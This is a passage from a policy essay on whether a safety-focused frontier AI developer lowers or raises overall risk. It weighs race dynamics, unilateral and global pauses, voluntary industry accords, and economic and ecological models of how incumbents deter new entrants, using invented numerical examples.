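Thompson, who writes about the technology business, reached a similar view from outside. He asks why Anthropic, which thought Mythos so dangerous, released Fable, a version with guardrails, two months later and then fought a government that was restricting access. In a passage the writer Molly White quotes in *Activity tagged "Anthropic"*, he answers that Anthropic really believes it is the only company sufficiently concerned about superintelligence, and that this "excuses decision after decision". Cynics think the company's warnings are marketing. Thompson also thinks OpenAI lost its lead partly because of internal conflict after ChatGPT.

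If Thompson is right, sincere concern about safety can be a commercial advantage. Staff who believe winning is good for the world will probably work harder and argue less than staff who suspect they are doing harm. A safe leader might therefore put more pressure on rivals than a cynical one would.

In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-standing AI safety organisation, considers AI executives' claim that they can't stop the race to superintelligence but can race more safely than their competitors. Soares is unsure whether building superintelligence on those terms is moral. He is confident, however, that anyone who takes on the responsibility of building it has an even greater responsibility to do everything in their power to "change the circumstances".

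A leader has some control over whether others race. That is a reply to the "if" in Anthropic's calculated bet, which takes the arrival of powerful AI as given. Amodei's call to slow the whole industry is an attempt to change the situation, but Soares doesn't think he has made the case plainly enough. Soares says Amodei changed the subject when the journalist Anderson Cooper asked him in September whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans. A leader that plays down the danger in public makes it harder for everyone to argue for restraint.

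### The dangerous valley

Safety work can also increase risk by making a dangerous system safe enough for its developer to deploy. Guest and colleagues call this the "dangerous valley" problem. A developer won't deploy a system that is likely to cause a disaster, because the disaster would hurt the developer too. A very safe system is fine for everyone. At some levels of safety in between, deployment is worthwhile for the developer but bad for society, because the developer collects much of the benefit and bears only part of the harm.

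In an example with invented numbers, a developer gains 10 from deploying a system and loses 100 if there is a catastrophe, so it will deploy if the chance of catastrophe is below 10%. Society gains 20 but loses 2,000, so it should want deployment only if the chance is below 1%.

| Chance of catastrophe | Does the developer deploy? | Expected result for society |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | No | 0 |
| 5% | Yes | −80 |
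| 0.5% | Yes | +10 |

If researchers cut the risk of an entrant's system from 15% to 5%, and the chance of entry rises from 10% to 80% as a result, society is worse off. The entrant now adds about 4 percentage points to the total risk, up from about 1.5. In the earlier formula, r has fallen to a third of its value, but q has risen eightfold.

This is a problem for the race-to-the-top argument. If a rival's model is too erratic to sell and the rival copies half of the leader's safety methods, the model may become just reliable enough to release. Copying precautions makes the world safer only if rivals copy enough of them, or if something else stops rivals from deploying in the valley. Guest and colleagues suggest licences for risky systems and limits on how many developers can deploy them. They still expect alignment work to do a lot of good overall.

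The valley also depends on the developer knowing roughly how dangerous its system is and caring about its own losses. A reckless developer would deploy at 15% anyway, so in its case any improvement in safety is a gain. The problem is therefore worst with self-interested companies that calculate carefully.

### Would a reckless leader do the same?

Much of this case applies to any leader, safe or not. A reckless company that made a fortune from AI would also show that AI is profitable, and rivals would hurry to catch up. Other countries would probably fear it at least as much. Its methods and model outputs would also leak, perhaps faster if its security were poor. A careful company, by contrast, can withhold research and delay releases.

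Legitimizing is different, because a company can make others look responsible only if it has a reputation for responsibility itself. The advertising effect of warnings and Zarkesh's duty to stay ahead also depend on the leader caring about safety, or at least being thought to. The dangerous valley depends on someone producing safety methods that others can use, and a careful leader produces more of them.

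Which routes count against a safe leader depends on what it is compared with. A comparison with no leader should include every route, while a comparison with a reckless leader should include only what the safe one adds. In the earlier example, five possible entrants each bring a 5% risk. Suppose that any leader raises each entrant's chance of coming in from 0.5 to 0.7, and that respectability raises it to 0.8 if the leader is safe. Total risk is then 20.1% with the safe leader and 20.5% with a reckless one whose own risk is 5%. Respectability cancels nearly all of the safe leader's advantage, and would cancel the rest if it raised each entrant's chance to about 0.82.

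### Would it have happened anyway?

Defenders can reply that most of these entrants would have come without a safe leader. Guest and colleagues make this point about parts of their own argument. They say that accidental help from safety research may add little because many people are already trying to make AI more capable, and that AI's potential power gets plenty of attention regardless. Alexander objects to asking careful companies to stop unilaterally with no plan for what happens if the race continues. Anthropic has made a similar point about pauses, saying that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead" (quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*).

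The reply is strong for 2026, because everyone has seen that AI makes money and would still know it if Anthropic closed tomorrow. It is weaker for the years when only a few groups were developing frontier AI. Ngo expects that the ChatGPT team told itself someone else would launch such a product if OpenAI didn't. But he says the others most likely to do so were also researchers nominally motivated by alignment, who were giving the same excuse. Each group could truthfully say that it made little difference alone, but together they may have made a large difference.

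Even if a company would have entered the field anyway, the timing also matters. If it enters in 2026 instead of 2028, everyone has two fewer years to prepare, even though the final list of developers is the same.

The reply conflicts with the claim that a safe leader keeps dangerous developers out. If they would come whatever the leader did, then the leader doesn't deter them and only adds its own risk to the total, as in the first set of invented numbers. Its defenders would then have to argue that it takes a worse company's place, makes rivals more careful, or helps to pass laws that bind them.

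## The case that shared limits matter more than who leads

Defenders and critics of a safe leader both think it matters a great deal who is ahead. Others think it matters much less, because each developer gains by going faster whoever leads. They argue that the danger won't change much until something slows all the developers down together.

Here is the argument with invented numbers. Two developers, A and B, compete for a prize worth 100. If they go at the same speed, they get 50 each. If one races while the other goes slowly, the racer gets 80 and the other gets 20. Each developer adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe if it goes slowly and 5 if it races, and each of them would lose 300 in a catastrophe.

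| | B goes slowly | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slowly** | 38 each, 4% risk | A gets −1, B gets 59, 7% risk |
| **A races** | A gets 59, B gets −1, 7% risk | 20 each, 10% risk |

Whatever B does, A does better by racing, and the same is true for B. So both race and end up with 20 each, when they would have had 38 each if both had gone slowly. If A is replaced by a careful developer that adds only 2 percentage points of risk even at full speed, the total risk falls from 10% to 7%. That reduction is worthwhile, but both developers still race. A limit that bound them both would cut the risk to 4%.

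The result depends on how much the developers think they have to lose. If each would lose more than 1,000 in a catastrophe, the 3 extra percentage points of risk would outweigh the 30 gained by racing, and both would slow down without any agreement. People who think AI might kill everyone should surely put the loss that high, so the example doesn't explain why they also race.

### Why Coxon resigned

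*A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reprints the statement that Jacob Coxon posted when he left Anthropic in September. Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, writes that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill us all by the end of the decade, and that some who sound measured in the press admit in private to being afraid. By his account, people at Anthropic race anyway because they expect everyone else to behave worse. In the example, they think a win for B would be a disaster in itself, so going slowly wouldn't make them feel safer.

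Coxon objects to treating the race as inevitable. He calls it a gamble that "should not be launched from a private company's Slack", and thinks that anyone who tries to solve alignment at top speed should first be extraordinarily confident that there is no better path. He is fairly hopeful about an agreement between American companies, because the attack on Hugging Face and similar warnings have made it more viable. He is less hopeful about preventing a global race, and thinks that doing so may require a sacrifice as large as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

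Coxon moved from one leading company to another with a stronger reputation for safety, and he concluded that neither was acting responsibly, though a resignation statement can't show that limits would work.

### Four ways to slow down

People who want AI companies to slow down disagree about who should do it and who should make them.

| Proposal | Who slows down | Who sets the limit | If others refuse |
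|---|---|---|---|
| Global pause (Plan A) | All the countries that could build frontier AI | Governments, by negotiation | No pause |
| Government pacing (Amodei) | Developers in democracies, then China if possible | Governments working with industry | Anthropic takes some steps alone |
| Company limits (Altman and Brockman) | Labs that agree | The labs | Other labs carry on |
| Stopping alone | One developer | That developer | It stays stopped, or resumes |

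Plan A comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. In its later *AI 2040*, a series of alarming incidents convinces the US government that AI is getting out of control, and governments negotiate a halt. Scott Alexander's earlier dialogue, *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, defends a kind of mutual pause in which America and China would slow the training of new systems but could keep running existing ones. Alexander admits that China might refuse, or agree and then cheat.

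Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that cheating on shared limits is a serious problem because AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. If existing models keep running, inspectors also have to tell whether a data centre is running an old model or training a new one. But Rendall and colleagues think advanced AI could help monitor arms control agreements.

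Amodei wants to slow AI development but rejects a pause as both infeasible and undesirable. Besides worrying about authoritarian states, he thinks AI's benefits are too large to give up and that companies can build it safely. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) lists the three steps in Amodei's September essay. First, companies would admit outside evaluators. Next, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to bring in authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible".

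In November Amodei described the middle step as democratic governments and industry governing the pace together, and he proposed legislation to do it. Government involvement matters because a law with penalties would reduce what a developer gains by racing, which a promise between companies would not do.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI labs agree among themselves on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would change over time, and a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

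Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, the measure of text prediction that Zarkesh welcomed. A model with a perplexity of 10 does as badly as if it were guessing the next word from ten equally likely ones. In his December reply, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, and that a limit based on it would push labs towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks and can make it much more useful without making it better at predicting text. That is a good objection, since a lab that had reached the limit could keep improving its models through reinforcement learning. But it supports adding more measures at least as much as dropping perplexity.

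### What the companies have signed

The closest thing to a common rule so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the companies agreed to four layers of protection for their frontier models:

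- safety controls
- internal monitoring
- independent audits
- oversight by the company's board

None of these commitments restricts speed, so a company could satisfy its auditors and its board while doubling the pace of its research. The Accord also creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), so a company that breaks its commitments faces no penalty under it.

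The Accord's audits, if they are real, might still reduce the risk that each company adds at a given speed of development. The White House is also considering whether to make the commitments binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). But all six signatories are American, and for now each gains as much by racing as it did before.

### The case against stopping alone

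A developer that believes in shared limits has to decide what to do while none exist. It could stop alone and tell the world why. Alexander calls this SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", and argued in *Against SURA* in October that it would make things worse.

*Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the three demands Alexander has in mind. The first is that companies that take alignment seriously stop, even if they expect the race to continue without them. The second is that their employees quit, including those who work on alignment, even if they think their company is better than its competitors. The third is that countries that take alignment seriously ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if they expect a country such as China to carry on.

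He wants a global pause and thinks everyone should try for one, but he thinks it probably won't happen. The world would then fall back on Plan C, in which the careful companies get ahead and use their joint lead for alignment research. Much of our chance of a good outcome therefore depends on Plan C going well. Without a pause, the careful companies' lead is the only extra time anyone will have for that research. A careful company that stops alone gives up its lead, and when its worried staff quit, the race continues with fewer people who care about alignment.

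The two plans also need different preparation. A global pause needs public awareness, well-informed politicians and technology to check compliance, while Plan C needs companies whose people take alignment seriously. Alexander says the traditional strategy was to support a pause while preparing for Plan C. He thinks SURA wrecks Plan C in trying to improve the chances of a pause, and that it hurts those chances too.

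In his view, stopping alone makes sense only to someone who believes some combination of the following:

- Alignment is very unlikely to succeed, at least under Plan C.
- Racing to superintelligence is wrong in itself, whatever the consequences.
- Racing uses up valuable time.
- People who quit help to raise awareness and bring about a pause.

Mowshowitz agrees that a pause may well fail, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks SURA could be right even if all four claims were false, because they aren't the only reasons for it. He also expects that reasonable versions of SURA would on balance help Plan C, though he isn't sure.

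Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, takes Alexander's side on economic grounds. Precautions cost money, so a company needs some market power as well as a lead to afford them. If the leaders paused, the trailing firms would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Decker also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, which makes a pause today look less urgent. (Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent.)

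### A defender or another attacker?

Alexander wrote a further reply after criticism from Vitalik Buterin, and part of it appears in Pace (2026), *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*. He says his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause agreed among the most careful companies. He accepts that the companies might fail to agree. But if you try your hardest to reach a deal and the other side refuses, he doesn't think you should demand that the better side surrender. Nobody asks good people to desert the Ukrainian army because war is evil, and a country that wants nuclear disarmament needn't give up its own weapons while its enemies keep theirs.

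Pace thinks these are the wrong comparisons. Suppose drug cartels in Mexico are building an army to overthrow the government. A group of citizens responds by building its own army to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. If the government defeats the cartels, Pace asks, should it reward the citizens' militia or arrest its members too?

Alexander and Pace disagree about what a careful company is. Alexander compares it to a defender whose weapons mainly threaten the enemy. Pace sees it as a second attacker, because a superintelligence that got out of control would be a disaster whoever built it. In the formula for total risk, they disagree about a, the leader's own risk, and about how much larger the risk from its rivals is. Alexander's analogies seem fairer if a careful company would bring a 2% risk and its replacement 20%, while Pace's seem fairer if those risks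 are 20% and 25%.

### Stopping with conditions

Alexander's argument is strongest against a company that stops for good. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) describes a milder version, in which a lab announces that it has stopped frontier training runs and perhaps also smaller experiments aimed at new capabilities. It defines the pause to suit its own teams and offers to adapt the definition as others join. It moves staff to alignment and products instead of firing them. If nobody follows, it resumes training.

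Alexander would rather have companies promise to pause if others do. Irving doubts that such a promise is any easier to get, though it sounds safer. Before keeping it, a company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had really agreed, and companies tend not to act on such evidence. A company can pause by itself without making that judgment, and Anthropic has already delayed one training run.

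Whether a company should take the risk of pausing depends on how much its pause would raise the chance of a wider one. In an earlier example, total risk was 13.7% with the careful company in the race and 16.3% with a less careful one in its place. Suppose a global agreement would reduce the risk to 5% and has a 10% chance of happening if the careful company keeps going. The average risk is then about 12.8%. To lower that average by stopping for good, the company would have to raise the chance of an agreement from 10% to more than about 31%.

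The company loses only part of its lead if it resumes when nobody follows. If a failed pause leaves the risk at 14.5% instead of 16.3%, the chance of agreement has to reach only about 18%. That is still a lot to expect from one company's example, but much less than stopping for good would require.

### Does leading help or harm an agreement?

So far the chance of agreement has been a fixed number, but pursuing a lead might change it. Zarkesh's letter blamed Anthropic's hawkishness for making cooperation harder. Buterin reaches a similar conclusion in *Contra Scott on SURA*, using an idea from Alexander's older writing. Logical debate is an "asymmetric weapon" because it works better for people who are right, while violence works just as well for anyone. Racing is more like violence, because anybody who thinks they are the good side can do it, and Buterin suspects that in most conflicts both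 sides have decent reasons to think so. A shared limit avoids this problem because the parties don't have to agree about who deserves to win.

Rendall and colleagues have the same worry about countries. Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and a 2024 congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI first. They think China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American push for a commanding lead could provoke the race it is meant to win.

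A pause can also be hard to agree on because it freezes everyone's position, which suits the leader and requires everyone else to stop trying to catch up. The larger the lead, the worse this looks to the followers. In 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, it offered to put atomic energy under international control and eventually give up its bombs. The Soviet Union wouldn't accept the terms. But in 1972, when the two countries were much more evenly matched, they agreed to limit their missiles. Two cases don't prove much, but they fit the idea that near-equals reach deals more easily.

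On the other hand, a leader can offer to give up some of its lead or share its technology, which a company in last place can't do. A leader that asks everyone to slow down is also harder to accuse of just wanting time to catch up, although rivals may suspect it of wanting to stay in front.

This autumn's events partly support the bargaining argument. Cheng calls the other labs' support for Amodei's September essay a rare moment of agreement between competitors on something so critical. OpenAI then made its own proposal, and Anthropic offered to collaborate. But the Hugging Face attack had already frightened the industry, and Coxon credits such warnings with making a deal more likely. Anthropic and OpenAI were also nearly level by then. The episode is therefore better evidence that closely matched labs will talk after a scare than that a dominant leader can get its rivals to negotiate.

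China is a harder case. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination on safety while "holding the line on export controls", and he applauds the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline requires little of either side. It would be much harder to get China to accept a limit on speed while the controls stay in place, because China would be agreeing to stay behind without access to the best chips. The United States could use its lead to bargain by offering to relax the controls in return, but Amodei doesn't want it to make that concession.

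## Do established occupants keep newcomers out of markets and ecosystems?

Whether a safe leader deters dangerous developers is a special case of an older question. Economists have argued since the 1970s about whether an established firm can keep others out of its market, and ecologists have asked much the same about established species. In both markets and ecosystems, occupants usually make entry harder, but they prevent it only under fairly demanding conditions.

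### Capacity as a threat

An incumbent may threaten a price war to keep rivals out, but a price war would hurt the incumbent too. Once a rival has entered, the incumbent usually does better by sharing the market, so a rival that foresees this can ignore the threat.

Spence (1977), in *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing*, argued that existing firms can deter entry by holding enough capacity to make it unprofitable, even if some of that capacity sits idle while nobody enters. This works partly because the investment is irreversible. Dixit (1979), in *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence*, modelled entry as a game in which the incumbent acts beforehand to change what the entrant expects to happen afterwards.

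Suppose a monopoly is worth 100, a shared market is worth 40 to each firm, and entry costs 20. In a price war, the entrant would earn 10 and the incumbent 50, before subtracting the entry cost and the 30 the incumbent must spend on extra capacity to fight. If the incumbent waits until the entrant arrives to buy the capacity, fighting leaves it with 20 and sharing leaves it with 40, so it shares. The entrant foresees this and enters. If the incumbent has already bought the capacity, the 30 is spent either way, so it compares 50 with 40 and would fight. The entrant would lose 10 by entering, so it stays out, and the incumbent keeps 70 after paying for the capacity.

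Anthropic's commitments to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power look like this kind of spending, but a data centre has more uses than a chemical plant. A chemical plant can make only a few products, while a data centre can train models, serve customers or do work for someone else. A company that can rent out its spare computing hasn't really committed itself to fighting newcomers. And if customers want more AI than the industry can supply, even huge capacity won't push prices low enough to ruin a newcomer.

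### Who has more to lose

An incumbent may also have more to gain from keeping a rival out than the rival has from getting in. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued this in 1982, and *Patent Races and Market Structure* (Vickers 1985) sets out their model and the debate that followed. Suppose a challenger can enter a monopolist's market only by winning a patent on a competing product. With the same values as before and no entry cost, the challenger would pay up to 40 for the patent. The incumbent would pay up to 60, the difference between the 100 it gets as a monopolist and the 40 it gets if it has to share the market. So the incumbent wins the patent for a little over 40, and the monopoly survives. This result requires only that two competing firms earn less between them than one monopolist would.

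However, the incumbent has to block every way into the market, because the challenger needs only one. If either of two patents would let the challenger in, the incumbent would have to spend 80 to save 60, so it gives up. Vickers shows that the outcome depends on how fiercely the firms would compete after entry. If competition would leave each of them with only 10, entry is worth 10 to the challenger and costs the incumbent 90, so the incumbent could afford to block as many as eight ways in. But if new ones appear every year, it has to keep paying to block them.

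A newcomer has many openings in AI, such as a cheaper model, an open-weight model, a new training method or a product for one profession, and no leader could buy up all of them.

Deterrence gets harder again with several incumbents. Suppose two firms earn 40 each and a third would reduce everyone to 25. Entry is worth 25 to the newcomer but costs each incumbent only 15, so neither will pay 25 alone to prevent it. Together they would lose 30, so they would gain by sharing the 25, but each would rather the other paid. Vickers finds that a joint venture can solve this problem, though only if the patent wouldn't greatly reduce costs. Anthropic and OpenAI are nearly level, so the two-incumbent case fits AI better than the monopoly case.

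### Competing with your own product

In Gilbert and Newbery's model, bidders know exactly what they are buying. Jennifer Reinganum replied in 1983 that nobody knows when research will succeed, and that the incumbent makes money from its old product in the meantime. Say the old product brings in 10 a year until somebody invents a replacement that takes the whole market. Working harder gives either firm a better chance of winning that market, but for the incumbent it also brings forward the day when its 10 a year stops. The incumbent therefore tries less hard, and the challenger is more likely to win.

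Reinganum's result applies to inventions radical enough to make the old product nearly worthless. For smaller improvements, the incumbent's wish to protect its monopoly can still be the stronger motive. Vickers thinks the two sides also disagree because they make different assumptions about who moves first, and that none of these assumptions is satisfactory if each firm can set its research effort only once.

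*Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2017) measured these forces among makers of hard disk drives between 1981 and 1998, when 3.5-inch drives were replacing 5.25-inch ones. Igami built a model of the industry from annual trade reports and simulated what firms would have done if they had ignored each incentive in turn. Established firms had strong reasons to move before their rivals and could innovate more cheaply than entrants, but they still innovated less readily. Their reluctance to take sales from their own older drives can explain at least 57% of the gap between them and entrants.

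I expect this reluctance to be weaker at an AI company whose rivals are a few months behind, because those rivals will soon take its old model's customers anyway.

 The leader then has little to gain by waiting, and newcomers are less likely to catch it defending an old product.

A leader that deters entrants by innovating quickly also moves the frontier. Bao and Eeckhout (2023), in a preliminary draft, estimate that large American firms now invest too much in innovation in order to keep competitors out, while small firms invest too little or never enter. They put the cost at more than 15% of output in 2019, though this estimate depends on their model's assumptions. If AI works the same way, the leader lowers q, the chance that a developer enters, through the rapid innovation that its critics complain about. The remaining developers have to hurry, which may raise r, the risk that each one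 brings.

### When a small lead is enough

In 1983, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues asked in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* when a patent race continues and when it collapses into a monopoly. In their simplest model, two firms spend at the same rate, and each firm's chance of making a discovery grows with its experience. If the prize is too small for both to expect a profit when both keep going, the firm that started later drops out immediately, however small the other's lead.

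The follower quits now even though it has almost as good a chance of making the discovery. The leader will be the first to reach the point where carrying on is worthwhile whatever its rival does. The follower would have to quit then, so it saves money by quitting now.

The race can continue if the follower has some way to overtake the leader. If research comes in stages, a follower that finishes the first stage early becomes the favourite, and the old leader may drop out. Secrecy can have a similar effect. In another model, each firm can move one or two steps at a time and sees its rival's progress only after a delay. A firm that is two steps behind quits, but a firm that is one step behind sometimes quits and sometimes sprints, so the leader can't safely take its time. As the delay gets shorter, the lead needed to end the race approaches zero.

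AI research advances in stages, and companies keep some of their progress secret. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, give the example of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which came out in September 2024. OpenAI said little about its methods, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Companies also keep their best models in-house, so nobody knows exactly how far behind each competitor is.

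A more basic problem is that a small lead ends the race only if the market can't support two developers. The similar valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI suggest investors think it can. Vickers adds that whether a leader is "far enough ahead" depends not only on the gap but also on how much each side values the prize, how patient it is and how good it is at research. A defence ministry might keep going when it is so far behind that a company would have given up.

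*Two Ways to the Top* models a follower that, instead of quitting or continuing as before, switches to a "crazy" method of innovation once it falls far enough behind. A single success with that method puts it in the lead. The method isn't necessarily unsafe, but a developer with no hope of catching up by ordinary means might well gamble on skipping precautions. In that case, a big lead would leave fewer rivals but more reckless ones.

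### What happens in real markets

Deterrence is hard to measure because entry that never happens leaves no record. *How Do Incumbents Respond to the Threat of Entry?* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2008) partly addresses this problem using data on Southwest Airlines, a low-cost carrier. When Southwest already flew from Cleveland and then started flying from Washington Dulles, for example, it became much more likely to fly between the two. Across the data, Southwest had an 18.5% chance of entering a route in any given quarter when it served both airports, about 70 times the chance when it served only one. The paper could therefore examine what the other airlines did after the threat appeared but before Southwest flew the route.

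Incumbent airlines cut their fares before Southwest began flying a route. Fares were 17% below their earlier level by the time Southwest was operating at both airports, and 29% below it after Southwest entered the route, so more than half of the total fall came before entry. The incumbents didn't clearly add flights or seats, which counts against the idea that they were using spare capacity as a threat.

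It is less clear that the incumbents were trying to keep Southwest out. On 223 routes where Southwest was almost certain to arrive, fares didn't fall significantly beforehand, which suggests that incumbents cut fares only where they had some hope of deterring it. But the data were too limited to show that these routes differed from those where its arrival was less certain. The incumbents might instead have cut fares to keep their customers loyal once Southwest arrived.

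If the established airlines did want to keep Southwest out, they mostly failed. By the end of 2004, Southwest had entered 533 of the 704 routes it had threatened, or about 76%. Perhaps it would have entered more without the fare cuts, but nobody can tell from these figures how many.

Being first doesn't give much protection either. Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis (1993) used old publications to trace about 500 brands in 50 product categories, so they could count pioneers that had since disappeared. About 47% of the pioneers had failed, and their average market share was only 10%. The firms that led each market early in its growth did far better, and on average they had entered 13 years after the pioneer. A leader that has built a large market is therefore probably harder to dislodge than one that merely entered first, although good firms may become leaders and survive for the same reasons.

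The dispute over "kill zones" is closer to AI. Investors use the term for the area around a large technology company where start-ups struggle to raise money because the company is expected to copy or buy them. Sai Krishna Kamepalli, Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales (2020) found that after Google and Facebook made large acquisitions of software companies, venture capital investment in similar start-ups fell by more than 40% over the next three years. They suggest that customers don't switch to a start-up's product if they expect the large company to absorb it soon.

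But the hope of being bought is also a reason to start a company. Salant's *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* (1982) similarly argued that if the winner of a patent can sell it, an entrant that is better at research will always beat the incumbent to it. Tiago Prado and Johannes Bauer (2022) studied a larger set of takeovers by big technology companies and found that funding for similar start-ups rose for a while afterwards. The few deals in the earlier study may also have happened when investment in that kind of start-up was near its peak and about to fall anyway. Kill zones probably exist in some markets, but not necessarily around every large company.

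### Species that eat the same food

Ecologists have a rule that sounds stronger, the competitive exclusion principle, which Garrett Hardin summed up in 1960 as "complete competitors cannot coexist". In experiments published in 1934, the Russian biologist Georgii Gause grew two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled pond creature, in the same tubes and fed them the same bacteria. Each species did well alone, but one always died out when they were grown together.

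The competitive exclusion principle is weaker evidence for an incumbent advantage than it appears, because the species that survives is the better competitor under the given conditions, and that may be the newcomer. The principle also applies only to species that live in the same way. When Gause paired one of his species with another that fed mostly at the bottom of the tube, both survived.

In 1961 G. Evelyn Hutchinson pointed out that the principle seems to fail in any lake. Dozens of plankton species compete for the same few nutrients in the same water, so most of them should have disappeared. His main explanation was that conditions keep changing. A species that is winning in spring may be losing by summer, so none stays ahead long enough to eliminate the rest.

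Arriving first sometimes keeps newcomers out. Chicks from a modern hatchery never meet a hen, so their guts contain few bacteria at first and *Salmonella* colonises them easily. Esko Nurmi and Marjatta Rantala (1973) gave newly hatched chicks gut contents from healthy adult birds and found that the bacteria protected many of them from *Salmonella* given afterwards. This is the best example here of a safe occupant keeping out a dangerous newcomer. The gut is small and fairly stable, and the harmless bacteria use much of the space and food that *Salmonella* needs.

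The protection came from a whole community of bacteria, though, and mixtures have generally worked better than single strains. If the analogy holds for AI, several careful developers in different parts of the market would keep newcomers out better than one dominant developer.

In the wild, occupants are less able to keep newcomers out. Jonathan Levine, Peter Adler and Stephanie Yelenik (2004) combined the results of many experiments on invasions by foreign plants. Competition from resident plants and a greater diversity of residents both greatly reduced how well invaders established themselves and grew. Plant-eating animals reduced invaders' success about as much as competition did. But there was little evidence that any of these repelled invasions completely. Residents mostly limited how common an invader became after it arrived.

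Limiting an invader may be good enough for a farmer, who can live with a few weeds. Limiting reckless AI developers is less reassuring if one small developer could cause a catastrophe. A leader that cut a reckless rival's market share from 20% to 2% would have done very well commercially but might hardly have changed r.

### Does AI meet the conditions?

Established occupants exclude newcomers most effectively when both need the same resources, conditions stay stable long enough, and weaker competitors have no refuge.

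For commercial developers, the main shared resource is customers. A leader could keep them through network effects, where a product gets more useful as more people use it, or through switching costs, which make leaving expensive. Arbel and Tokson find few network effects in AI, and report the view that users increasingly treat models as interchangeable and switch between them based on price and convenience. They admit strong arguments on both sides. A company that has built its software around one model may find switching harder than someone using a chatbot.

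CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is more worried about incumbents because it thinks large technology companies can use their control of computing, training data, models and distribution to decide which other companies succeed. This doesn't really contradict Arbel and Tokson, because a company's customers can be free to leave even if it controls something its rivals need. But this power comes from owning data centres and popular products, so the developer with the best model may not have it.

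States and open-weight developers may not depend on customers, so a dominant developer that wins customers may not keep them out, just as the species that fed at the top of Gause's tubes did not starve the one that fed at the bottom. Nearly all developers need chips, so controls on chips are a more general barrier than one developer's success in the market.

A leading AI developer also helps its rivals through distillation, in which they train their models on the outputs of its models. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's report that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. The winning species in Gause's test tubes left less food for the loser, whereas a leading AI developer takes chips and customers from its rivals but gives them more data to train on.

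AI looks more like Hutchinson's lake than a chick's gut in its stability. Arbel and Tokson describe the labs changing places on the leaderboards every month. In stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines, by contrast, they say leaders have stayed ahead for decades because their advantage lies in factories and in manufacturing skill that is hard to copy. They doubt that self-improving AI would produce a lasting lead, because they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity.

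Falling prices discourage newcomers that want to make money, because they have to recover their costs while competitors keep charging less. But a newcomer that mainly wants the technology benefits whenever it gets cheaper to build. Cheap AI could therefore keep out ordinary start-ups while letting in states and ideologically motivated groups, which may well be the more dangerous entrants.

### The customers a careful leader turns away

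A safe leader deliberately leaves some of the market open to rivals. Anthropic, for example, refuses to sell to Chinese companies and puts filters on biology and cybersecurity. By Amodei's account, rivals already use Anthropic's biological filters as a selling point for their own models, so at least some of these customers have alternatives.

*Ensuring Market Entry or Survival During Disruptive Technology Innovation* (American Marketing Association, 2021) describes an entrant's choice between a niche, where the incumbent may leave it alone, and the mass market, where it will provoke a reaction. A leader that refuses certain uses on principle has more or less promised not to react to entrants that serve them. According to the theory of disruptive innovation, such entrants can then improve until they take the main market as well, though Sood and Tellis complain that the theory's definitions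 are vague and that it has been tested too little.

A refuge also has to be large enough to support an occupant. If a developer needs revenue of 10 to survive and the refused customers would pay only 4 in total, it can't survive on those customers alone. It could if distillation and cheaper computing cut its costs by two-thirds. Such a developer probably couldn't pay for a frontier model of its own, but it might copy one, and it would have little reason to add the precautions its customers came to it to avoid.

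This doesn't mean the leader should serve everyone. Suppose serving the risky customers would add 1 percentage point to the leader's own risk, and a reckless developer funded by them would add 5. Refusing them is worthwhile unless it raises the chance of such a developer by more than about 20 percentage points. If a reckless rival is already established and would serve them anyway, refusing keeps the leader's own risk down but may give that rival more money to grow.

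The leader can shrink the refuge by refusing fewer harmless requests. Most biologists blocked by a filter have harmless questions, and their money could support a less careful competitor. The leader could keep that money from the competitor by checking who these biologists are and then serving them, much as Anthropic gave Mythos to selected cyber defenders before releasing it generally. It can't do this for customers with dangerous purposes. For them, the refuge lasts as long as one capable developer will sell to them or has released a good enough model for anyone to download.

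## Who has entered frontier AI, and why

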